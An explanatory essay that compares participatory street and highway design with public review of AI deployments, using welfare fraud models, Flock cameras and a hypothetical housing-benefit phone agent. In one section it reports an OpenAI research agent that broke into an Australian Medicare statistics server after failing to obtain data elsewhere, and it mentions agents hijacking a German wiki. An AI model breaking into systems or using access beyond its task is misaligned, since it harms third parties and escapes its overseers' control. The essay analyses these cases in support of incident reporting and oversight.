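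Affected people often supplied the evidence, and others helped them use it to pressure decision-makers. When Missouri published a plan to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. Before the plan took effect, they found that many people would lose care. Tenants in Brooklyn worked with a legal group to oppose facial recognition at the entrance to their building. Journalists, students, human rights organisations and regulators led or strengthened other campaigns.

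Most of the organisations that gave way did so by choice, often after publicity. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to screen reports of child abuse for four years when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator contacted the department, and within two weeks it decided to stop using the tool. Courts could force an unwilling organisation to act, but took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut the care budgets of some disabled people, whose lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to secure a settlement. Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have missed other motives, such as pressure from shareholders.

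Even a successful campaign may not help the people already harmed. In most cases, organisations did not reconsider decisions they had made with the abandoned system. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

### Elected bodies that can say no

Local governments in the United States have some of the clearest powers to refuse a system. Several have recently voted on cameras from Flock Safety, whose software reads number plates so that police can track vehicles.

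San Diego's council reversed itself within five months. A majority voted in mid-2026 to continue the city's Flock contract, but on 16 November the council voted unanimously to end it, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a broadcaster's report that the campaign group republished. Opponents had gained a majority a month earlier, when councilmember Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the contract, according to McWhinney's *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (2026). The crowd at the November meeting therefore probably did not decide the outcome, and any public influence on Whitburn must have come before his announcement. Pushback had also ended an earlier $30 million scheme to put cameras in the city's streetlights, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

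Elsewhere, objectors lost. Alameda County's supervisors voted 3–2 at the end of June 2026 to extend their Flock contract, despite a continuing dispute over data security (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). In Oakland, which is in the same county, a Privacy Advisory Commission examines surveillance technology, but the elected council decides. In December 2025 the council voted 7–1 for a $2.25 million contract covering nearly 300 cameras. The city had still not signed it eight months later (Oakland Review of Books, *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?*, 2026), so a vote doesn't always show what happens to a deployment.

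### Why some objections succeeded

Timing affected what objectors could change. Amsterdam's welfare recipients saw Smart Check about two years after the city started designing it, which was early enough to remove a variable but too late to help decide whether to build it. Once a system is in use, other work comes to depend on it. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could drop a chatbot more easily than an algorithm that allocates care, because officials who dropped the algorithm had to train people to make the decisions instead. Objectors get another opportunity when a contract expires. San Francisco's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, and KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock* (2026) reports growing opposition there.

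Objectors also need information, and a warning that stays inside an organisation is easy to ignore. COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, piloted an algorithm to decide where in the country to place refugees. Confidential reports had warned that some of its variables clearly related to ethnicity and created a high risk of discrimination. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, researchers and journalists who analysed the documents found that the pilot went ahead anyway. Because the reports were confidential, the refugees could not use them to challenge the algorithm. Amsterdam was much more open, but its welfare recipients gave their advice two months before the first bias test. They might have made a stronger case if the city had asked them again once it had the results.

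Objectors who could not refuse a system themselves had to persuade someone who could. The Participation Council could advise Groot Wassink but not overrule him, while San Diego's councillors could end a contract themselves. Elected bodies do not always side with the people a system affects, as the votes in Oakland and Alameda County show. They answer to all voters, many of whom may want the cameras or never expect to claim welfare. A body made up of affected people would represent them more directly, but Amsterdam never gave its Participation Council a vote and discontinued it in 2024.

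## What changes when harm is not tied to a place?

A road agency can use a map to identify most of the people it should invite to a review, because those who would lose their homes, hear the traffic or have to cross the road usually live or work nearby. Amsterdam could identify the people its Smart Check model would affect almost as easily, since they had applied to the city for welfare. Many other AI deployments affect people who can't be identified from a map or one office's files.

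Roads also affect people far from the route, so the difference between roads and AI deployments is one of degree. Highway planners have long had to deal with through traffic, displaced congestion and drifting exhaust fumes, and some of their methods could work for AI.

### People who don't know they are affected

Suppose the invented welfare office serves 1.2 million households. Its fraud system flags 2,940 honest claims a year, or about one for every 400 households. If a highway threatened that many homes, the owners would be neighbours and could meet in a school hall. The flagged claimants are mostly strangers to one another, and someone whose payment is late may blame the caseworker or the post without suspecting the fraud system.

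Through traffic poses a milder version of this problem. Commuters who use a road may live 30 miles away, so letters to nearby addresses don't reach them. But they all pass the same points, where an agency can count them or hand out questionnaires.

The welfare office could use its own records for the same purpose. It knows whose claims the system flagged, so it could write to 300 of those people at random. If one in 20 agreed to take part, the office would have a panel of 15 people with direct experience, without giving anyone's name to outsiders. The people who reply may still differ from those who don't. The office could also write to people who recently stopped claiming, some of whom may have feared an accusation.

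This works only if the deployer has a record of the people and is willing to tell them about the system. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a man who has never used it, the company has no reason to know he exists, and he can't object until somebody tells him what the chatbot wrote. To anticipate that harm, a reviewer has to ask people who regularly deal with similar cases, such as legal advisers, and the company needs a way for non-users to complain.

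### One model, thousands of deployments

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that when developers intend a model for almost every use, it is hard to choose whom to consult, and that this difficulty limits how far affected communities can shape the model. The paper calls this limit a "participatory ceiling".

They reached this conclusion after reviewing how AI companies already collect outside opinions. In the most common method, paid workers compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. The company trains a second model to predict these choices and uses it to adjust the first. The workers can choose between answers, but they can't object to the model being used in a welfare office.

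Anthropic asked a representative sample of 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model's behaviour or propose their own, then trained a model on the principles with broad support. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about ten people in such a sample. Even if all ten backed a principle that mattered greatly to them, it would fail unless many of the other 990 agreed. Participants also did not decide whether to develop the model or what other data to train it on.

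The review shows that participants have had little power over these models, but this doesn't prove that they could never have more. A company could let a panel veto a release, for example, and chooses not to. Even a panel with a veto, however, would have to consider banks, schools, hospitals and thousands of other users at once, and its members could have direct experience of only a few. This is the stronger part of the argument for a ceiling because it applies even if the company is willing to share power.

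Road design has a comparable problem because engineers across the United States use AASHTO's Green Book, and the residents of one street can't negotiate the standard lane width for the whole country. Reformers therefore worked separately on national guidance, state manuals and the design of particular roads.

Suresh and colleagues propose a similar division for AI. The "foundation" is the general-purpose model. Above it, a "subfloor" provides shared tools, rules and oversight for one field, such as clinical care or finance, and the "surface" is the individual applications. In the welfare system, claimants' organisations and benefits agencies could agree on tests that every fraud model must pass, and claimants in one region could then discuss how their own office uses its model.

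The middle layer would save a lot of work. If a model had 10,000 deployments, giving each its own panel of 12 would take 120,000 people. If the deployments fell into 50 fields with one panel each, 600 people could do the shared work, and deployers could add local panels where the risks were greatest.

However, a panel for one field can't retrain the underlying model, and an application built on that model inherits its biases. The panel can mainly threaten that agencies will refuse to buy, and this threat is more convincing if many refuse together. Suresh and colleagues illustrate their scheme with examples from clinical care, finance and journalism, but they have not shown that it gives people more influence in practice.

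Reviewers who share work across deployments may also be tempted to treat approval for one use as approval for the next. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give an example from aviation in *Unsafe at any AUC*. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences in the airliner's version, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a panel that has approved a language model to summarise benefits letters has learned little about whether the model should decide whom to investigate.

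### Changes after approval

A supplier can replace an AI model overnight. Suppose a panel of claimants approves the welfare system, which at that point wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest claims as fraudulent. A year later, the supplier installs a version that finds the same number of frauds but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims.

| Measure | Approved version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
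| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,940 | 4,900 |
| Share of flagged claimants who are honest | 65% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.7% | 94.7% |

Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, which a manager might overlook, but another 1,960 honest households come under suspicion each year. An update could also shift errors from one group of claimants to another without changing any figure in the table. Amsterdam found that a model could be biased in one direction when tested on old applications and in another when piloted on new ones.

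Roads change after approval too. New housing brings more cars, and navigation apps can send drivers down side streets planners didn't expect them to use. On Paris Pike, local governments dealt with later changes by setting up a commission that still reviews development beside the road. Residents will also notice the construction crews when an agency adds a lane. Claimants have no comparable way to see that their office has changed its software, so someone has to tell them.

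The panel could make its approval conditional on the 3 per cent error rate and on similar rates for different groups. The office would then have to test each update before using it, and return to the panel if an update exceeded the limits. It would also need to repeat the tests even when the software had not changed, because a rise in unemployment could bring in claimants unlike those in the original data. Reviewing every small correction in full would be wasteful, and might discourage the supplier from fixing faults quickly.

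### Harms that appear only in totals

Suppose a hiring system recommends 20 per cent of male applicants for interview but only 16 per cent of equally qualified women. Of every 100 women who apply, it rejects 84, four more than it would reject at the men's rate. About one in 21 of the women's rejections is therefore due to the gap, but no woman can tell whether hers is one of them. An auditor would need results for about 1,450 men and 1,450 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. A panel of 15 applicants could not reliably detect it by discussing their rejections.

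The harm from road air pollution is similarly hard to trace. Residents can smell exhaust, but a parent can't tell whether a particular road caused a child's asthma. To estimate the harm, researchers have to measure the air and compare illness across many people. Inviting more neighbours to a meeting doesn't replace those measurements, although the neighbours may be the ones who demand them.

Kroll and colleagues describe a model used in US healthcare to help decide which patients would receive extra care. Its developers used each patient's past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. An affected patient would have known only that nobody had offered her extra care. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that measuring illness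 by cost would produce it.

Auditors with access to the data are best able to find a pattern like this. Before the audit, patients could explain that people who can't afford a doctor may be very ill and still have low costs. That would give reason to question cost as a measure, even if no patient could calculate its effect. After the audit, patients could say what the hospital should do about the gap.

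Other harms build up over many uses of a system, even though each use looks trivial. Rezk and colleagues point out that search engines shape what people know over time. Users pay much more attention to the first few results, so a small difference in relevance between two articles can become a large difference in readership. A workshop participant who examines one list of results can say that it looks unbalanced, but a researcher needs thousands of searches to see whether the same sources keep ranking near the top.

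Statistics are less useful for small groups. Disabilities vary so much that an employer's data may include only two or three applicants with a particular condition, too few to reveal a difference in treatment. A speaker quoted in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a National Academies workshop report, objected to the view that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. She called for better methods and suggested advisory councils made up of people from affected groups. Such a council could learn that a timed video interview disadvantages people with speech impairments long before an employer had enough rejections to prove it.

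### A breach on the other side of the world

If a city narrows its main street, drivers may start cutting through the next town, whose residents had no vote on the change. In the United States, metropolitan planning organisations bring neighbouring local governments together partly to handle such effects. The city can also predict roughly where the cars will go, because they must use existing roads. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking a series of actions on its own, can cause harm in a country unconnected to the task.

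On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent that had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

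The site belongs to Services Australia, a government agency that holds information on about 27.5 million Australians, according to the national audit office, ANAO. The agent apparently did not reach patients' records. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or passwords. The Services Australia entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, also lists no known access to personal Medicare information.

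A deployment review would have missed this. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so a review that starts when a company puts a system to use would not yet have begun. Even if OpenAI had reviewed the task beforehand, it would have had no reason to invite Australian patients to discuss research on medical spending, because the agent turned to the Medicare site only after failing elsewhere. If the company had foreseen the target, the stakeholders would have included almost everyone in Australia, and few of them could have spotted a flaw in the agency's server.

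Security specialists were more likely to prevent the breach, by restricting the agent's access to the internet or fixing the server. Once it had happened, the Australians most needed to know about it, and they had to wait:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back over billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public.
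- The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI had noticed the harm and put it on record while the agency that could fix the server knew nothing about it. The prime minister's department (PM&C) found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (2026) that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks but not this novel incident. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

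In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Officials also suggested making it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor.

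Compulsory reporting seems the best available substitute for an invitation in such cases. It can't prevent the first breach, but it lets the victim close the gap and warn others. It also creates a record that doesn't depend on journalists. Fortune (2026) reports that in another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

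National rules may still leave gaps, because Australia can penalise a company with offices and customers there more easily than one with neither. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese used the breach to argue for global safeguards. Such safeguards would require governments to agree, whereas two neighbouring towns can usually appeal to the same state.

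### AI with an address

Some AI is tied to a place. Police cameras cover certain streets, robotaxis stop at certain kerbs, and data centres draw water and electricity from local supplies. A road agency's way of finding the people affected works fairly well for these systems, and public bodies such as San Diego's city council already have powers to refuse deployments.

People near a system do not necessarily know about it, however. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 study of AI in the streets of four British cities and of Logan, Australia, where companies had tested delivery drones. The researchers walked with residents, asked people to mark AI on maps, and in Edinburgh put a large black box on the pavement to start conversations with passers-by. Participants often couldn't tell whether a camera, lamp post or billboard used AI. One described "machines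 that are literally over our heads", and many felt left out of decisions about AI.

The groups were small and many participants had been recruited by the researchers, so the study can't show what share of passers-by are unaware of the AI around them. But a resident who sees a bulldozer knows that something is about to change, while a council can add face recognition to an existing camera without altering how the street looks. Reviewers of street AI would therefore need to put up notices and explain what the equipment does before asking for opinions. Taylor and colleagues note that early British trials were often not disclosed. South Wales police were using facial recognition on the street well before anyone had settled whether they should, and in 2020 a court ruled that they had used it unlawfully.

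Data centres are easier to notice and can provoke disputes much like those over highways. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with an air-cooled design that needed much less water.

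The refusal changed the project's terms but did not end it. It also shifted part of the burden to people well beyond the site, because they share the electricity supply and air cooling generally uses more electricity. The council considered the building but not the AI that customers would run in it. If the hypothetical welfare office had been one of those customers, Tucson's residents could have bargained over the water that cooled its computers but would have had no reason to ask about payments suspended hundreds of miles away.

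Robotaxis have both local and distant effects. A wheelchair user can report that the cars keep stopping in front of a dropped kerb, and the company can change where they stop. Analysts need records of many millions of miles to tell whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A software update can change the cars' behaviour in every city at once. A city may not be able to refuse the cars, as in California, because state agencies issue the permits there.

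Even so, local approvals may give governments some influence over harm that happens elsewhere. After the Medicare breach, officials' decisions on new data centres in Australia came under closer scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), although no data centre in Australia had caused the breach. PM&C recommended encouraging leading AI companies to do research and training in the country to give the government more leverage over them. A company that needs land, power and permits has a reason to answer a government's questions. But a government that badly wants the investment may be reluctant to use that leverage, and a town that approves a data centre is poorly placed to represent people harmed in another country.

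### Other comparisons with road safety

Cars may be a better model than streets for harms that have no fixed place. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked the car industry for routinely blaming crashes on reckless drivers and bad roads. He argued that responsibility was spread across society and included the manufacturers. A defective car is dangerous wherever its owner drives it, so a safety regulator can order a recall without knowing the route. The manufacturer can then use registration records to find the owners. An AI developer could similarly warn every organisation that uses a faulty model, if it knows who they are.

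Kroll and colleagues took the title of their paper from Nader's book. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for AI models. For the welfare system, it would be the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A high AUC is desirable, but it doesn't determine how many people the office flags or whether it stops their payments. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and technology, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

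This argument fits the Medicare breach well. The harm required a capable agent, an internet connection, missing safeguards and a vulnerable server, and a slow warning prolonged it. No test of the model alone would have covered all of these. The argument also implies that recalls have limits, because a model that is safe in one organisation may be dangerous in another.

Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act on them. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that cold could make its seals fail. If AI companies behave the same way, noticing more hazards will not be enough. But investigators looking back from a disaster find the warnings that proved right and rarely count similar warnings that came to nothing. In its review, PM&C expects advanced AI to keep behaving in ways that even its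 developers struggle to predict, so some hazards will probably be new to everyone.

Rezk and colleagues describe a different argument, which Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing drew from the history of road and driver safety. The two argued that communities facing danger can make systems safer through their own practices. They see safety as something people live with day to day, which depends on social, economic and political conditions as well as on a system's features. One of their examples is the Green Book (unrelated to AASHTO's design manual of the same nickname), a segregation-era guide to hotels, restaurants and garages that would serve Black American motorists.

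The guide is especially relevant to people who don't share a neighbourhood. Its readers were scattered across the country but could learn from one another where it was safe to stop. Claimants, job applicants or drivers for a delivery app could similarly pool their experiences and discover that what looked like personal bad luck was happening to many of them. The AI Incident Database does some of this for harms that become public, but it can't list a breach that a company has kept secret.

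Pooling knowledge puts much of the work on people already at risk and does not by itself remove the danger. The Green Book helped travellers avoid businesses that would turn them away, but in much of the country those businesses had no legal duty to admit them until Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

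## What would an AI deployment review modelled on street design look like?

Suppose a city wants an AI agent to answer phone calls about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The agent would explain the rules, tell callers how their claims are going and record changes such as a new job. Staff would still decide the claims. The city gets 100,000 of these calls a year, and 20,000 callers hang up before anyone answers. The example and its figures are invented, but real agencies have similar plans. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has sought a conversational agent, costing up to £23.4 million, to help with some benefit calls, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*.

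A review modelled on street design would borrow from CSS a jointly agreed purpose, a real option of not going ahead, and a record of commitments. It would borrow from complete streets a list of people the service must work for, with published exceptions. The city would also have to keep reviewing the agent after launch.

### Agreeing on the problem

The city's technology department might define the problem as slow, expensive calls. That definition favours an AI agent, much as defining a traffic problem as a shortage of road space favours a wider road. Under the road procedure, claimants, tenants' advisers, caseworkers and phone staff would write the purpose and need statement with the department before it approached any supplier. They might point out that some people lose money because they miss a deadline printed on the second page of the city's letters. A faster phone line would not help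 these people, because they don't know they have to call. If the group defined the problem as people losing benefit they are owed, the solution would include a clearer letter.

People can contribute at this stage if someone helps them understand the subject. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that used comic strips and similar prompts to discuss AI projects with community members. Participants questioned whether developers had chosen a problem that mattered and raised structural issues that developers had not seen.

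The statement also sets the measures of success, and a poorly chosen measure can hide poor service. The US Social Security Administration reported that callers to its national line waited 7 minutes on average in September 2025. The inspector general's audit, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), shows that the agency counted anyone who accepted a callback as waiting zero minutes. People who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took just over an hour. The averages also excluded about 25 million calls that year that ended without service. The auditors found the published figures accurate and the service much improved, but claimants who waited an hour for a callback would probably have asked for a different measure.

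The city hasn't chosen an agent at this stage, so nobody can learn how the one it picks will fail. For example, the group could not know that the agent would sometimes mistake a weekly rent for a monthly one.

### A real option of not deploying

The city then compares the agent with the alternatives, including spending the same money on more staff. Not deploying is a real option only if someone outside the technology department, such as the elected council, can choose it before the city signs a contract. Suppose staff give wrong information in 3 per cent of calls, and the agent would do so in 8 per cent.

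| Option | Callers who hang up unanswered | Callers given wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 20,000 | 2,400 |
| Hire more staff | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| Agent takes 60,000 calls, staff take 40,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

Compared with hiring, the agent leaves 10,000 fewer people unanswered but misinforms 3,300 more. A caller who gets no answer may try again, but one who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may never apply. On these figures, the agent is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times the harm of no answer (10,000 ÷ 3,300). Claimants and their advisers can judge that ratio better than engineers can, because they know how much harm each kind of failure does.

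This comparison could stop the city from buying an unreliable service when extra staff would help people more. It would not show whether the supplier had underestimated the error rate. If the agent is wrong in 15 per cent of its calls, 10,200 callers get wrong information, and the agent is the better choice only if a wrong answer is less than 1.3 times as harmful as no answer. The city needs technical tests to find the true error rate.

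The figure of 60,000 calls is uncertain too. In Riverside, California, people who ring the city's 311 line for non-emergency requests can choose between a person and an AI assistant called Rivy. Rivy has taken only about 6.5 per cent of the calls, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). At that rate, the housing benefit agent would take 6,500 calls and do little to shorten the queue. More people might choose the agent if the wait for a person were long, but they would hardly be choosing freely. Riverside's chief innovation officer said the city gave callers a choice because other agencies had received complaints after making AI the only way to reach them. A city may therefore have to choose between an agent that people can easily avoid and one that greatly reduces the wait.

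### Whom the line must serve

For the benefits line, the equivalent of a complete streets list might require the following:

- **Callers with speech impairments:** the agent understands them, or passes them to a person after one failed attempt.
- **Speakers of other languages:** they get the same information as English speakers, in the languages that claimants use.
- **People without a phone:** they can get the same help at a counter, by letter or through an adviser.
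- **Caseworkers:** they receive accurate notes of each call and enough time for the harder cases that the agent passes on.

The list would catch failures that an average hides. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's 60,000 callers have a speech impairment and it fails half of them. That is 600 people a year, but it adds only one percentage point to the overall failure rate. Derby City Council in England has a phone assistant that lets residents speak in their preferred language and has answered 57 per cent of all enquiries, according to Technology Record's *Derby City Council launches UK’s first generative AI phone assistant*. That figure alone doesn't show whether people who speak other languages get answers as often as English speakers do.

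Naming the groups also avoids a weakness of general duties to consult, which can leave out the people affected. *Democratizing AI* (2023), a policy brief by the law professor Gilman, describes an app that US home care workers must use to record their visits. One worker, who cares for her disabled sister, could not get into the system for several weeks, and her pay arrived late. Federal law required states to seek "stakeholder input" on such systems but did not define the term, and labour and disability advocates had no part in the decisions.

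The city could still overlook people whose abusive partners listen to their calls, unless an adviser thinks to add them to the list. These callers may be unable to answer the agent's security questions honestly.

If the city couldn't serve a listed group, an official outside the benefits department would have to sign an exception. If the agent couldn't speak Somali at launch, for example, the published exception would give the reason, the number of claimants affected, the substitute (perhaps a human interpreter within ten minutes) and an expiry date. This would prevent the city from quietly leaving Somali speakers out. It would not help them if the supplier listed Somali as a supported language but the agent spoke it badly, because nobody would think an exception was necessary.

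### Commitments and review after launch

Participants may accept some risks in return for promises. The city might promise that a person will take over within five minutes of a request, that the agent's mistakes will never count against a claimant, and that fraud investigators will not receive the recordings. A public log would list each promise with its owner, its deadline and a link to evidence that the city was keeping it. Claimants' organisations could then notice if investigators began using the recordings.

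These promises should also go into the supplier's contract because, as Saxena and colleagues point out, most public agencies buy AI systems rather than build them. Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires suppliers to show how they will involve citizens throughout a project, though in 2025 the city was still working out how to evaluate such requirements.

The log won't help catch a harm that nobody foresaw. For example, if a software update shortens the agent's answers, the agent might stop telling people in arrears about an emergency fund. The city never promised that the agent would mention the fund, so the log wouldn't reveal the change. Repeating the same test calls after each update would. Britain's housing ministry is building automated checks of this kind for Local Transcribe, a transcription tool for council housing officers. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government*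 (2026) explains that the checks will monitor quality and detect bias over time, so the team can move away from periodic manual reviews.

The claimants' panel would see these results and could recommend a pause. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a scheme for governing the AI that cities use to assess and design public space. The scheme's triggers would also suit the phone line. They include clusters of complaints, use beyond the approved purpose, and drift, which here would mean that the agent's answers had gradually changed.

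Even a careful review can miss people who give up without complaining. In the Social Security audit, 87 per cent of callers who answered a survey said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but people who dealt only with the automated service could not take that survey and had to leave feedback on a website instead. In Riverside, about three-quarters of calls to Rivy stayed with the assistant. That figure came up when someone asked how accurate Rivy was, but it may include callers who believed a wrong answer and so had no reason to ask for a person.

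### Harms that need tests, incident reports or an audit

Five members of the panel could each make a trial call to the agent. If it fails one in five calls from people like them, all five trial calls would still succeed 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). A technical team could run many more calls from recordings. If the agent handles 59 calls from one group without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than 5 per cent of such calls, because an agent that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of handling all 59 (0.95⁵⁹). This holds only if the recordings resemble real calls. Claimants could help by suggesting cases a developer may not have thought to include, such as a caller with two part-time jobs and a lodger.

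Security specialists would have to check whether a caller can trick the agent into revealing another claimant's address. Claimants can say how dangerous such a leak would be, but few would know how to find one.

The review needs incident reports to find rare harms. Suppose the agent tells a tenant in one call in 20,000 that she can stop paying rent until the city decides her claim. That would happen about three times a year, and a random check of 300 transcripts would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one of those calls. A tenants' adviser is more likely to discover the mistake when the landlord threatens eviction. The city therefore needs a way for advisers, landlords and claimants to report errors, and it should be required to warn other cities that use the same agent.

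An outside audit is the best protection against a department that chooses measures that make it look good. The Social Security audit, which began with a senator's request, reported the 25 million unserved calls alongside the published averages. But audits can miss problems that auditors don't look for. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before, and the audit did not test whether callers got the right answers. The city's auditors should be able to compare transcripts with claim files and interview people who hung up.

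### Which parts have been tried?

Researchers have proposed most of these steps for AI but tested few of them. Gilman's eight principles come from experience with environmental and anti-poverty policy. For one of them, Gilman quotes US Department of Transportation guidance that agencies should budget for public involvement and have qualified staff oversee it. The principles cover the whole life of a system, starting with the decision to adopt it. Gilman also wants laws that give people enforceable rights to take part, which goes further than most road guidance. Some of the supporting evidence is encouraging. In studies of environmental programmes, for example, technical advisers for affected communities led to better decisions. But Gilman reports no trial of the eight principles on an AI system.

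The closest match to the road procedure is the five-phase lifecycle in *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Citizens would share decisions from defining the problem through design, building and launch to maintenance. The last two phases raise questions that a road agency seldom faces, such as how long an approval remains valid, what should trigger a return to an earlier version, and how to renew people's consent when the system gains new functions.

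The lifecycle grew out of four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil society advocates. The participants thought the approach was feasible within normal budgets if everyone's role was clear, but they included no lay citizens, who would have to give up their free time for it. According to the paper, nobody has measured what the lifecycle costs or whether it reduces harm. The participants also did not settle who would be responsible if a community vetoed a system that officials had a duty to provide.

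Saxena and colleagues are similarly cautious, finding only limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Their paper proposes a conference workshop and contains no experiment. They note that by 2021, at least 20 US jurisdictions had passed laws giving the public oversight of police surveillance technology. These laws slowed police purchases and brought community leaders into evaluations that usually take place out of public view, though this does not necessarily mean they reduced harm.

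The most relevant trials took place in Montréal, where researchers asked residents to help design AI that evaluates streets. In the Street Review project, 28 people recruited through community organisations gave more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street inclusive or excluding. The researchers grouped these into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve participants in focus groups then scored photographs of 20 streets, first alone and then after discussion, which led some to revise their scores or interpret a criterion differently.

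Mushkani reports that a model trained on 120 rated images then scored 45,000 more. On images kept out of its training, its predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the ratings. That is a close match, but the ratings came from only 12 evaluators, who can't represent a whole city. Photographs also don't show harassment or how the police treat people, which can matter more than benches and trees to someone deciding whether a street is safe. Transcripts of benefit calls would have a similar limitation, since they leave out questions the caller was afraid to ask.

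A second Montréal project, LIVS, used residents' preferences to adjust a model that generates pictures of public spaces. At a later workshop, 25 residents compared its pictures with those of the original model:

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the adjusted model | 700 | 33.3% |
| Preferred the original model | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

More than half of the comparisons had no winner, and the adjusted model won 70 per cent of the rest. Mushkani treats a high share of neutral answers as a reason to hold more discussion or look for other evidence, but acknowledges that some of these answers may reflect tiredness. A city that reported only the 70 per cent figure would greatly exaggerate residents' support for the adjusted model.

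These trials are good evidence that residents can set criteria for an AI system and that a model can apply them widely. They did not test whether participation prevents harm. The pause powers, the standing panel and the public register of agreed and disputed criteria are still proposals, which Mushkani illustrates with an imagined road redesign. The housing benefit panel could easily copy one practice from Street Review, which is to write down each member's concerns before the group discusses them, so that a confident speaker doesn't keep a quieter member's concern off the record.

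### Which deployments justify the full process?

The full process would be wasteful for most software. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on city governance, proposes four tiers, with stricter requirements for systems that can do more harm. Mushkani designed them for AI in public space, but they adapt fairly easily to other city services. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

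| Tier | Main requirements | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low-impact internal analysis | Documentation and periodic review | Forecasting the number of calls each day |
| 2. Support for planning and maintenance | Public notice, a written charter and panel review at set stages | Choosing which pavements to inspect |
| 3. Public-facing output, or real influence over resources | Every checkpoint, readiness for an outside audit and enforceable ways to object | The housing benefit agent |
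| 4. Enforcement and other uses that affect rights | Special authorisation and legal safeguards, or a ban | Searching call recordings for signs of fraud |

The tiers are open to interpretation, and a department that wants to avoid scrutiny will argue for a low one. The city could ask whether a mistake might cost someone money or a home, whether the person could avoid the system, and whether staff could reverse the damage. The benefits agent might do serious harm by all three measures. Riverside is also developing a tool that tells people when a planning application lacks a document. That tool would do much less harm, because an applicant who gets a wrong warning can check the form or ask a planner.

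The thesis suggests a panel of 12 to 18 people that meets every three months, with pay, childcare, translation and independent facilitation. For 15 members, a year might cost:

- $9,000 in pay, for four meetings of five hours each (including reading time) at $30 an hour;
- $6,000 for travel, childcare and interpreting, at $100 per person per meeting;
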